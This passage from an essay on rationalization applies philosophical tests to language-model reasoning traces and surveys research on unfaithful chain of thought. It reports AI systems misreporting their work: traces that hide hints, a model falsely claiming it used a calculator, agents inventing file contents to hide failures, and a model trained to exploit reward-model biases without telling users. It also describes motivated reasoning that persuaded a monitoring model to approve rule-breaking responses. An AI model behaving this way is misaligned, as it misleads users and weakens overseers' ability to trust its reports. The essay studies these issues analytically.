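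Cushman accepts that rationalizing has social benefits and fits some of them into his theory. An instinct is hard to pass on, but people can put beliefs and desires into words for others to adapt. If you tell a friend with a peanut allergy to eat some cookies without saying why you eat them, you may make her ill, but if you say you love the peanuts, she knows to avoid them. Cushman thinks this kind of communication and coordination belongs with self-benefitting rationalization, and that the self-serving kind is more likely to explain how shared beliefs hold a group together.

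But the friend with the allergy benefits because the reason you gave was accurate. Suppose Dana tells a friend that people who handle cash must pay for their own mistakes. If Dana later gives him too much change, he may expect her to let him keep it, and he will probably be disappointed. Her excuse helps him predict what she will do only if she sticks to it.

### When a fiction becomes true

Cushman describes the beliefs and desires we construct as a "useful fiction", but some philosophers question that description. Roskies points out that a constructed belief stops being a fiction once people act on it, as the tennis player's aim would if she acted on it in her next match. In the same way, Dana's principle about cashiers could become her real reason for keeping another overpayment, but it would be no better justified than when she first thought of it.

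Cushman groups Roskies with Levy, and with Veit, Dennett and their colleagues, as critics who question whether people have beliefs and desires to reason from. Their doubt draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room to be warm, without supposing that it has a mind. Perhaps we describe ourselves in the same way, and reason itself is a fiction.

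Cushman replies that reasoning means using a model of the world to predict the consequences of possible acts, then choosing an act by how much one values its consequences, and that experiments show people doing this. A person adjusting a thermostat often reasons this way, though the thermostat does not. This is a good defence of his claim that we have plans for rationalization to improve. It establishes less about moral excuses, because Dana could predict what would happen if she kept the money, and her mistake was about whether she was entitled to it.

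### Living up to an excuse

An excuse can also improve someone's conduct if she has to live up to it. Altay and Mercier argue that by giving a reason, we tell others that we share their values and will keep acting on them, and we lose their trust if we don't. Jesse Summers argues, more hopefully, that people who rationalize sincerely come under pressure to be consistent, which can help them work out which reasons are good.

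For example, a landlord turns down an applicant because he dislikes her accent, and tells himself and her that he always requires references. The next applicant, whom he likes, has no references. The landlord must turn him down too, drop the rule, or admit that references were never his reason. If he keeps to the rule from then on, he will choose tenants more fairly as a result of a prejudiced decision. That improvement depends on his having picked a decent rule, and it doesn't excuse what he did to the woman. Philip, who gave a succession of arguments for slavery, would only have become more consistent in doing wrong.

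People don't always feel bound by what they have said, either. Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall, who study choice blindness, report that people who accept and defend a switched answer may favour it in later choices. But some go back to their original choice, apparently ignoring the arguments they have just given against it. Dana is even less bound by her excuses, because she made them silently and nobody can remind her of them.

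### What remains for moral values

Applied to values, Cushman's argument is most convincing when a person acts against her own interest. Suppose a company allows its managers to dismiss people by email. One manager thinks there is a 0.3 probability that she owes her staff a conversation, but when the time comes she can't bring herself to send the emails and goes to see each person. She would do this with probability 0.9 if she owed it to them and, because it means a miserable afternoon, with probability 0.2 if she didn't. Her confidence that she owed them a conversation then rises to 0.66. Dana also started from 0.3 but reached only 0.33, because what she did was in her interest.

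This assumes that the manager's reluctance responds to what she owes people, but Cushman's theory doesn't guarantee that. Cushman says that reasoning improved in this way serves biological fitness, and he leaves philosophers to decide whether they want that kind of improvement.

He also compares rationalizing to *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting moral principles and judgements about particular cases until they agree. The manager can treat her reluctance as one of these judgements, and ask whether she would expect the same of another manager and whether the people she dismissed were glad that she came. If Dana asked herself what she would expect of another customer, she would have to give the money back.

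## Whether a language model's stated reasons produce its answer

To apply Schwitzgebel and Ellis's Test A to Dana, we have to judge whether she would have been about as confident that she could keep the money if she hadn't had her excuses. We can only guess, because we can't rerun her decision without them. Researchers can do something close to this with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. They can delete or rewrite part of the reasoning it wrote before an answer, then get a new answer to the same question.

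### What a reasoning trace is

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the question and everything it has written so far, picks one, and repeats the process with that token added. Many models write a passage of reasoning before they answer, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, because the user asks for it or because their developers trained them to.

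Dana's excuses came after she felt lucky, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings after making it. A model's trace comes before its answer, and the model calculates the answer from a text that includes the trace. But the trace can come first without helping to produce the answer, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The text also includes the question, which may be enough to determine the answer. Before the model writes the first word of its trace, it has already turned the question into long lists of numbers, its *activations*. These may favour one answer so strongly that the trace would almost always end there.

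A *faithful trace* states the factors that determined the answer. A trace can be true and well argued without being faithful, just as Barry could report his exam marks accurately even though his belief that he would get an A came from hope.

The causal-inefficacy and post-hoc accounts suggest different experiments. On the causal-inefficacy account, a trace is a rationalization if the reasons in it don't explain the answer. Researchers can cut the trace short, insert an error or substitute another trace, and see whether the answer changes. They can also plant a hint in the question, to give the answer a known cause, and check whether the trace mentions it. On the post-hoc account, a trace is a rationalization if the answer was settled before the model wrote its reasons. To test this, researchers can make the model answer early, or try to predict the answer from its activations before the trace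 ends.

### Counting the answers that change

The simplest measure is the share of answers that change when someone alters the trace:

R = (number of answers that change) ÷ (number of questions)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes reasoning traces for 100 yes-or-no moral questions, such as whether a nurse may lie to comfort a dying patient. The researchers delete the traces, ask again, and find that 8 answers change, so R, the share of answers that change, is 0.08. Some answers would have changed anyway, because models usually pick their tokens partly by chance. If the researchers instead have the model write a fresh trace for each question, perhaps 5 answers change. The difference of 3 is too small to distinguish from chance.

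Now they replace each trace with one that argues for the opposite verdict, and 85 answers change, so R is 0.85. This doesn't contradict the first result, because deleting a trace tests whether the model needs it to reach the verdict, while replacing it tests whether the verdict follows what the trace says. Similarly, Ruth would have gone on believing in her son without her memory of Tuesday evening, but a clear memory of him wheeling home a strange bicycle might have shaken her belief. A low R after deletion therefore doesn't prove that the stated reasons had no effect on the verdict.

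Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning mode off and on, three times in each mode, and compared the majority verdicts. Turning reasoning on changed the verdict in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. The models also labelled the ethical framework behind each verdict, such as utilitarian or deontological, and these labels changed more often, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios.

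The models chose from six labels but only two verdicts, so the labels had more room to vary. This weakens the comparison with Philip, who kept his conclusion about slavery while changing his arguments for it. Even in a single mode, repeating the question changed the label in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, and the verdict in up to 7. Most of the changes that Madur found may therefore be noise. The contrast between the modes was also weak in some models. Claude wrote an average of only 33 tokens of reasoning per question, and Gemini still reasoned a little in the mode Madur labelled instant.

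### Cutting, corrupting and replacing traces

Lanham and colleagues gave an assistant model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut off its reasoning traces after each sentence, and asked for an answer each time. The trace changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra word problems. The model got 96 per cent of the easiest science questions right with or without a trace, but a trace raised its algebra score from 28 to 43 per cent.

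In a second test, researchers used another model to put a mistake into one sentence of the original model's reasoning, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30 per cent of "Huhulians" own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so 7.2 per cent of Huhulians own at least four. The other model changed the 24 per cent to 20. The original model continued from the mistake and got 6 per cent, which was not among the choices. It answered 4.67 per cent, although the correct figure was also a choice and was slightly closer to 6. Here the stated reasons clearly affected the answer.

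The science traces look like rationalizations on both accounts, since the model usually gave the same answer wherever the trace was cut off. But the deletion test can't distinguish a model like Ruth, which could reach its answer from either the question or the trace alone, from a model whose answer doesn't depend on the trace. Inserting mistakes into the trace helps separate the two cases, and this also changed answers to science questions much less often than answers to algebra problems.

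Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a trace might help even if its stated reasons did not. The extra text might give the model more room to calculate, or the exact wording might carry information that a human reader would miss. Replacing the traces with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering without a trace, and paraphrasing them did little harm, so neither explanation seems right for this model.

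A reasoning trace can influence a model's answers without making them more accurate. On a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 per cent, yet they affected the answers more than on any other set except algebra. On a sentence-completion task, traces lowered accuracy from 71 to 66 per cent. The causal-inefficacy account does not count reasons that produce a wrong answer as rationalizations, because they still explain the answer.

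*MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, with criteria written by experts for judging how well a model reasons about them. Replacing a model's reasoning trace with one that argued for the opposite choice changed 80.7 to 92.3 per cent of choices, while replacing it with one that agreed changed only 1.3 to 9.3 per cent. So models' moral choices can depend heavily on the trace they are given. But if the substituted traces stated their conclusions, a model could have copied the conclusion and ignored the argument. The result also doesn't show whether a model's own trace could have supported either choice.

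*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) gives better evidence that the content of moral reasoning matters. It identifies two models whose choices departed from their own moral judgments. Asking these models to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices back towards those judgments more than a non-moral task of the same length did. For one of them, OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect, though the estimate is imprecise. OLMo-3 rarely finished reasoning within its 512-token limit, so it usually had to answer from an unfinished trace. When given 2,048 tokens on sixteen scenarios, it made the same decision in twelve. This suggests that most decisions were settled by the time the shorter trace ended, but not that they were settled before it began, as the post-hoc account would require.

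### Hints that the trace leaves out

In another kind of experiment, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

In an early study, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples that favoured a certain answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the bias, but the models gave other reasons in their traces. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this research to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote traces that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions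 models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

Newer studies distinguish the trace from the explanation in the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of twelve open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its trace in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in its answer in 0.5 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and in both in the remaining third or so. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0 per cent of its traces and none of its answers, though these figures come from keyword counts and are approximate. It also found that models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving breaking a rule.

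Judging by these results, the explanation in the answer looks much more like a rationalization than the trace does. A user who reads only the answer will usually see reasons that leave out the hint, even when the model wrote about it in the trace.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that never mentions the hint may still be faithful. An omission is different from a false explanation, as with the shopper who mentioned the knit of the stockings but not their position. A hint could make the argument for answer B more convincing, and that argument could then produce the answer. On the causal-inefficacy account, a trace that gives this argument isn't a rationalization, because the argument helped produce the answer. But the trace is incomplete, and a reader who relied on it alone would trust the answer too much.

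A hint can also be a good reason. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested how planted influences affect models' moral choices, such as which patients to treat first. When the influence was a set of worked examples, the models' reasoning traces often described the examples as evidence of a hidden rule for the task. That is a reasonable inference, and a trace that states it is reporting the model's grounds for its choice. When the influence was meant to push a model towards one demographic group, the model sometimes moved the other way, and its trace typically discussed discrimination or fairness. Here, too, the trace mentioned the kind of consideration that seems to have affected the choice.

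Hints may work differently on moral questions than on factual ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) classified 500 traces from cases in which models had given in to a misleading nudge, such as an appeal to authority or to what most people think. In 34.8 per cent of the factual cases, the trace reached the correct conclusion but the final answer followed the nudge. This is causal inefficacy, because the stated reasons supported a different answer. It happened in only 16.0 per cent of the moral cases. In 81.6 per cent of the moral cases, the nudge had entered the reasoning, and the trace never reached the correct verdict.

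The moral traces could therefore pass a causal test, because their reasons may well have produced the answer, even though the nudge had influenced which reasons appeared. The classification depends on the researchers' view of which moral conclusions are correct. It also covers only cases in which the models gave in to the nudge, so it doesn't measure how often nudges corrupt moral reasoning in general.

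### The same answer to opposite questions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests whether traces also mislead without an artificial cause such as a planted hint, using pairs of questions with opposite correct answers. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one trace, it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those traces, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

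Each trace looks fairly sensible by itself. We can see that something is wrong only by comparing them, as when we compare how Dana judges herself with how she judges a stranger. If the point about continents had been the model's reason, it should have applied to the first question as well.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or towards no on that whole type of question, and the lean favoured the wrong answer on the question it did worse on. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget to 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek R1 at 0.37 per cent. These are older models now, and even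 among them, those that wrote long traces usually had lower rates.

The researchers call the pattern *implicit post-hoc rationalization*, but admit that they haven't established whether the answer or the reasons came first. Changing the wording might change which facts the model retrieves, and those facts might then lead it to a different answer. In that case the stated reasons would produce the answer, and the error would come from the retrieval. This can't explain every case, because in the typical model 18 per cent of the unfaithful pairs contained different arguments but no inconsistent facts. The researchers also found that the activations partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began. However, about half of the pairs involved only inconsistent facts, and for these the retrieval explanation remains possible.

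They found a different problem in competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, was asked to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one combination for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n above 1. It correctly answered that only n = 1 works. Either the single failed example was enough to produce that answer, or something other than the stated argument produced it. On the causal-inefficacy account, the trace is a rationalization only in the second case.

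This method is harder to apply to moral questions, because a model that gives different reasons in two cases may have noticed a real difference between them. Researchers can instead change something that has no moral relevance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) varied details such as the order of the possible responses and the position of the instructions, and the verdicts of four reasoning models shifted substantially. One of them, QwQ-32B, wrote long traces full of "but wait" and went back and forth between alternatives without becoming more consistent. These shifts resemble those of the philosophers who judged Switch differently depending on whether they had read Push first. They show that the traces leave out an influence on the verdict, but not that the considerations in the traces had no effect.

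Kasat and colleagues compared the justifications 13 models gave in six moral dilemmas with the choices they made. They classified the justifications by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of responses, although most human adults reason at the fourth. Justifications and choices mostly matched, but some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers judged more typical of lower stages, a mismatch they call *moral decoupling*.

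This is weak evidence of rationalization. Kohlberg's stages describe a person's reasons, and someone at any stage may conclude that a man should steal a drug to save his wife, or that he shouldn't, so a choice isn't a very reliable sign of a stage. Stronger evidence is that each model used nearly the same level of justification in every dilemma and under every kind of prompt. If a model appeals to dignity and universal rights in every case, those appeals probably don't explain why it chose one option over another in a particular case.

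### Reading the answer before the trace ends

Researchers test the post-hoc account more directly by training a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict a model's final answer from its activations. If the probe succeeds on activations from before the trace begins, those activations already contained information about the answer.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a search engine. The probe could predict this with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. They then *steered* the model by altering its activations in the direction the probe had identified, which reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model often justified the new decision in its reasoning instead of resisting it. *Post-Hoc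 Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly reports that steering a model's early answer can lead it to confabulate support for the new one.

These traces resemble the explanations in Johansson and colleagues' card trick, in which participants defended a photograph they had not chosen. But the participants received the wrong photograph after choosing, whereas the researchers changed the activations before or while the model reasoned. The steering may therefore have changed the trace, which may have changed the decision. Jones's Baptist is a closer comparison, because his upbringing affected which arguments he found convincing. If the trace did change the decision, it would count as a rationalization on the post-hoc account, because the conclusion was favoured in advance, but it might not on the causal-inefficacy account, because the written reasons helped lead to that conclusion.

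A successful probe is also weaker evidence than it seems. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a model's activations must contain information about the next word it will write. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activations just before it named a wrong candidate. In 96.6 per cent of cases, one probe identified the candidate the model was about to name. Another probe of the same design identified the final answer in only 22.1 per cent of cases, compared with 18.6 per cent for guessing. A probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, but was right 85.7 per cent of the time one token before.

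In this case, an apparently settled decision was mostly preparation for the next word. But in a test of Qwen3-8B on general exam questions, the final answer was much easier to read with a probe than the next candidate. Because the model, the questions and the type of probe all changed, the experiments don't show which change reversed the result.

*Why2Speak* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would act or abstain, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Through the first three-quarters of the trace, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as a prediction from the text alone. At the end it scored 0.976. The model's decisions seem to have formed late rather than in advance, so the post-hoc account gives no reason to call its traces rationalizations. The researchers warn, however, that a probe at the end may only be picking up what the model has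 just written.

Sometimes a model's activations favour a different answer from the one its trace reaches. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a physics question on which the probability of the correct option, as read from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, was at least 0.89 at each of fifteen steps. The written calculation came out at 0.5 metres per second when the right answer was 1.58, and the model wrote that its result matched none of the options. This calculation therefore wasn't what favoured the correct option. But the paper also describes a mathematics problem on which the answer became readable only when the model wrote it down, after the step that contained the inference. So this method may detect that a model is about to write a certain answer without detecting whether it has solved the problem.

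### Easy questions, hard questions and moral ones

Whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends partly on whether the model could have answered without it. Lanham and colleagues tested this with addition problems, whose difficulty they could control. Reasoning changed the answer less often when the sum was easier and when the model was larger. On seven of eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Similarly, an accountant may write out the same steps a child needs to do a sum, but only to show how she got the result.

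In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from each point in a trace. At the same points, they also cut the trace off and forced the model to answer, and had another model read the trace so far and report whether the reasoning model had settled on an answer. They used exam questions from MMLU, which mainly require recall, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

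On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could tell the answer from the trace. On the science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed per step, with 0 meaning they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces did not fully track its answers even on hard questions. Stopping once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80 per cent on the recall questions and 30 per cent on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

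They describe the unnecessary reasoning as *performative*. On the post-hoc account, those traces are rationalizations, because the model kept writing as if its answer were still open when it was effectively settled. But the traces still carried some information, since passages in which the model backtracked or changed course appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted considerably.

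*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) goes further and argues that a model's real reasoning takes place in its activations. This is true in the sense that every token is computed from activations. But the algebra and science results indicate that on hard questions the computation often depends on the written text, and changing the text changes the answer. Similarly, a person doing long division on paper thinks in her head, but she would still get a wrong result if someone altered one of her digits.

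Early answers and unfaithful traces don't always go together, either. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compared questions on which a model strongly favoured an answer beforehand with those on which its preference was weak. When the preference was strong, the model mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace, as we would expect on the post-hoc account. Unfaithful traces were more common when the preference was weak. A post hoc trace can therefore state the real grounds for an answer, and a trace can misstate the grounds even when the answer was still open.

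It isn't clear whether moral questions should be grouped with recall questions. A yes-or-no verdict needs no long calculation, and Madur's models nearly always gave the same verdict whether or not they reasoned first, much as they did on recall questions. But he also selected 21 scenarios on which the models disagreed when they answered without reasoning. On these, reasoning raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. The effect is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests he ran, but it suggests that traces may matter more where the verdict is in doubt.

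In MoReBench, models usually changed their choice when given a trace that argued for the opposite one, so moral traces probably have some effect. If the traces that models write for themselves seldom change their verdicts, the most likely explanation is that these traces seldom argue against the verdict the model already favoured. Researchers would have to test whether the same model, given equally good arguments on both sides, tends to write down only those that support its first answer, because deleting a trace can't reveal this.

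## Whether a language model can have a motive or deceive itself

Suppose researchers gave a model equally good arguments on both sides of a question, and it wrote down only those that supported its first answer. On the motivated account, the model would be rationalizing only if a distorting factor had made it favour that answer and then biased its search for reasons. Dana's distorting factor was her wish for the $20. A language model has no use for money, but its distorting factor might be the opinion of the person asking, an answer planted in the question, a character it has to play, or the rewards it received in training.

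### Hints, opinions and personas

A distorting factor has to be poor evidence for the conclusion, and some hints are good evidence. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes the hints that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used in its 2025 experiments. In one, a Stanford professor indicated that the answer was A. In another, the user thought the answer was A but was curious about the model's view. In a third, the model was told that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and was then given a supposedly correct answer. The suggested answers were wrong, but the hints contained no sign of that.

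A model that follows the professor does what a sensible student would do, and a leaked answer looks like even better evidence. A trace that omits these hints misreports the model's grounds, but the grounds were reasonable. The user's guess is more plausibly a distorting factor, because people who ask a question usually don't know the answer. A model that looks for arguments for A mainly because the user likes A gives that guess far more influence than it deserves.

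People also ask models to play a character, or *persona*. According to *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), a model's scores on reasoning questions fell by 33 per cent on average when it played a physically disabled person instead of an able-bodied one. A disability has no bearing on the answers, so the persona distorted the reasoning. But it seems to have made the model worse in general without making it favour any particular conclusion. If so, the model was biased but had nothing to rationalize.

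A political persona is closer to a motive because it comes with conclusions to defend. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, mention earlier work in which assigned traits biased models in ways similar to motivated reasoning. To test whether models without a persona would show similar biases, they repeated four experiments on political opinion with ten models. In one of the original experiments, people who expected to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on an energy law.

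No model's answers closely matched the human pattern. The models' average correlations with people ranged from −0.08 to 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), and one model declined to answer too often to be compared. These results are only weak evidence that models reason without bias. The original experiments worked by reminding people of a loyalty they already had, and a model without a persona may have no party to be loyal to. Pate and colleagues also measured how closely models resembled people, so they could have missed a model that was badly biased in a way people aren't.

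### Working backwards from an answer

In 2025 Anthropic researchers graphed the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes one test in which they gave the model a complex problem with an expected solution and asked it to check the solution. The solution was wrong, but the model's written reasoning supported it. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the solution and had not tried to solve the problem.

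In a hypothetical case, a user expects the answer 14 from a calculation whose last step doubles a number. A model can write 7 for that number without calculating it. The 7 seems to confirm the user's answer, but the model wrote it only because of that answer. The user's suggestion therefore meets both requirements of the motivated account, since it favours a conclusion and corrupts a step in the argument for it.

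When the researchers gave the model the same problem without a solution, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed. Its account was false, but nothing had biased it towards one answer, so it was confabulating and not reasoning from a motive.

A reader of Anthropic's post about the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, compared the first case with the way Claude writes rhymes. Claude chooses the word that a line should end with and then finds a sentence that leads to it. Human poets do this too, and they aren't rationalizing, because a line of verse isn't evidence that its last word is correct. Working backwards is a fault only when the steps are meant to support the conclusion. If the comparison is right, the ability to plan towards a chosen ending may be enough to produce a rationalization, whether or not the model wishes for anything.

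### Training a model against its instructions

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether a model's training could be a distorting factor. They used *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to give responses like those that have scored well. Using questions that offered a choice between a reward now and a larger one later, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, to recommend the immediate reward and another to recommend the delayed one. A third copy learned to prefer safe options, a fourth to prefer risky ones, and a fifth to comply with harmful requests. The researchers did nothing to encourage or discourage particular kinds of reasoning.

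They then gave each copy a "constitution", a list of principles that favoured the opposite behaviour. As training went on, all five copies followed the constitution less and gave more strained reasons for departing from it. One model's constitution required it to choose the greatest long-term benefit, but it took an immediate gain and argued, "I may not even need it in a year". Another decided that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to social change.

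To measure this, Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 of the examples. The two ratings matched in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, but in one case they were at opposite ends of the scale. Gemini also gave a 1 to the model that might not need its reward in a year. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so they could not report error bars, but reasoning became more motivated in all five settings, which is unlikely to be chance. They also found that such reasoning could persuade a small monitoring model to approve responses that broke the constitution.

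The prompt may have encouraged some of the rationalizing. In every setting except the one with harmful requests, the model had to state what it believed the right answer was before it went through the principles. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the constitution, the models complied more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training.

The reward that a model received for recommending quick gains is no evidence about what its constitution requires, and models with opposite training found excuses for opposite choices. This is a good reason to think that training distorted their reasoning. Training may instead have made them careless about instructions in general, which would be less interesting. One could check this by giving a trained model a constitution that agrees with its training and asking whether somebody else's choice complies with it. If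 the model reads the principles strictly in that case but loosely when they conflict with the choice it was trained to make, it has the same double standard as Dana.

Howe and Carroll say that motivated reasoning is independent of whether a trace is faithful, since a model may "say what it thinks" and still think "what it wants to think". This is right if a faithful trace only has to report the considerations the model weighed. But a faithful trace, as defined earlier, states the factors that determined the answer, and training was one of them. Jones's Baptist could likewise report every argument that convinced him and still leave out the upbringing that made those arguments convincing to him.

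Reasoning doesn't always lead models towards excuses. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models recommended deception less often when they reasoned first, and that longer reasoning had a larger effect. It suggests that deceptive answers are unstable, so writing more text tends to move a model away from them. As far as this explanation goes, these models had not been trained in a way that rewarded dishonest advice, whereas Howe and Carroll's models had learned to favour answers their instructions forbade. Whether reasoning helps may therefore depend on which answer the model favours at the start.

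### A motive or only a bias

A critic can reply that none of these models wants anything. Howe and Carroll borrow the idea of motivated reasoning from Kunda, for whom a motivation is a kind of wish or preference. Training made some recommendations more probable, but the critic sees no more reason to call this a motive than to say that a thermometer has a motive for reading two degrees too high. Kunda's evidence for motives doesn't carry over to models either. It came partly from experiments in which attitudes changed only when people were physiologically aroused, and a language model has no body.

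Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition avoids this dispute, because a distorting factor such as racial bias need not be a wish. The factor must distort the search for reasons as well as the initial conclusion, which a faulty thermometer doesn't do. So we don't need to decide whether a model has wishes to find out whether training or a user's opinion affects how it treats reasons as well as which answer it gives.

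Researchers looking for wishes in a model could refute its first excuse and see whether it finds another, as Philip did when he defended slavery. Talbott took this kind of resourcefulness as a sign that self-deceivers act intentionally. The test would not be conclusive, though. If training has made a conclusion very probable, the model may write a new argument each time just because arguments usually come before conclusions.

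*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) shows how easily a bias can look like a motive. It describes how *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools such as file readers, hide failures from the people they work for. An agent that can't find a file may fill in its contents from general knowledge and carry on as if it had read them. An employee who did this would probably be trying to protect his reputation. The paper suggests two simpler causes for the agent's behaviour. Training favours answers that look helpful and complete, and the agent may treat a message such as "file not found" as a minor glitch. The paper offers these as plausible but untested explanations. If they are right, an agent can hide a failure without aiming to deceive anyone.

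Other evidence suggests that a model can represent a reward as well as being shaped by it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For any point in a text, the lens lists the words that the model's activations there would make it more likely to say, immediately or later, on average across many contexts. These words often name something that the model never goes on to write.

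Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that other researchers had trained to please *reward models*, the programs that score responses during training. It had learned that these programs had biases, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate, and that it should exploit them without telling the user. The words "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question had nothing to do with the biases, such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without this training. This is closer to a motive than a habit of giving rewarded answers would be. But knowing a reward model's biases doesn't help with multiplying 17 by 23, so the presence of the words doesn't show that they were influencing the reasoning.

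### Running Tests A and B on a model

We can adapt an experiment from Mirtaheri and Belkin's *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) to Schwitzgebel and Ellis's two tests. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without hints. Some hints were an expert's opinion, and others were a label in the question's formatting that marked the correct choice. For the third kind, they wrote an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning.

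They called a response *motivated* if the model switched to the suggested answer, *resistant* if it kept its own, and *aligned* if it gave the suggested answer with or without the hint. The planted earlier answer produced the most motivated responses and the formatting label the fewest. Models also switched more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, as one would expect if suggestions have more influence when the evidence is less conclusive.

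A switch shows that the hint affected the answer. Tests A and B are about the justification, so they need two more comparisons. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the expert favours answer B and we ask the same question 100 times under each of these conditions.

| What the model receives | Times it answers B |
|---|---|
| Question only | 5 |
| Question and hint, with its own trace | 80 |
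| Question and hint, without a trace | 78 |
| Question and the trace written under the hint, without the hint | 30 |

The model would be about as confident without its justifications (Test A), since it answers B 78 times without a trace and 80 times with one. Researchers should also let it write a different trace, because the test covers finding other justifications as well as giving up the original ones. The justifications would seem too weak without the preference (Test B), since the same trace leads to B only 30 times once the hint is removed. For this comparison, the trace must not mention the hint.

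In MoReBench, models usually adopted the choice that a substituted trace argued for, so a model taking Test B might answer B because it is continuing a text that favours B, without judging the argument. It would be better to remove the trace's conclusion, present the rest as someone else's argument, and ask how strongly it supports B. The same model should judge this, because the test concerns what this reasoner would think without the preference.

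Both tests can therefore be run more exactly on a model than on a person. No one can make Dana forget that she would gain $20, but researchers can remove a hint, a persona or a user's opinion and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Removing the distorting factor is harder when that factor is training, because the obvious comparison, a copy from before the training, may also reason better or worse. This doesn't affect Test A, which only requires removing the trace.

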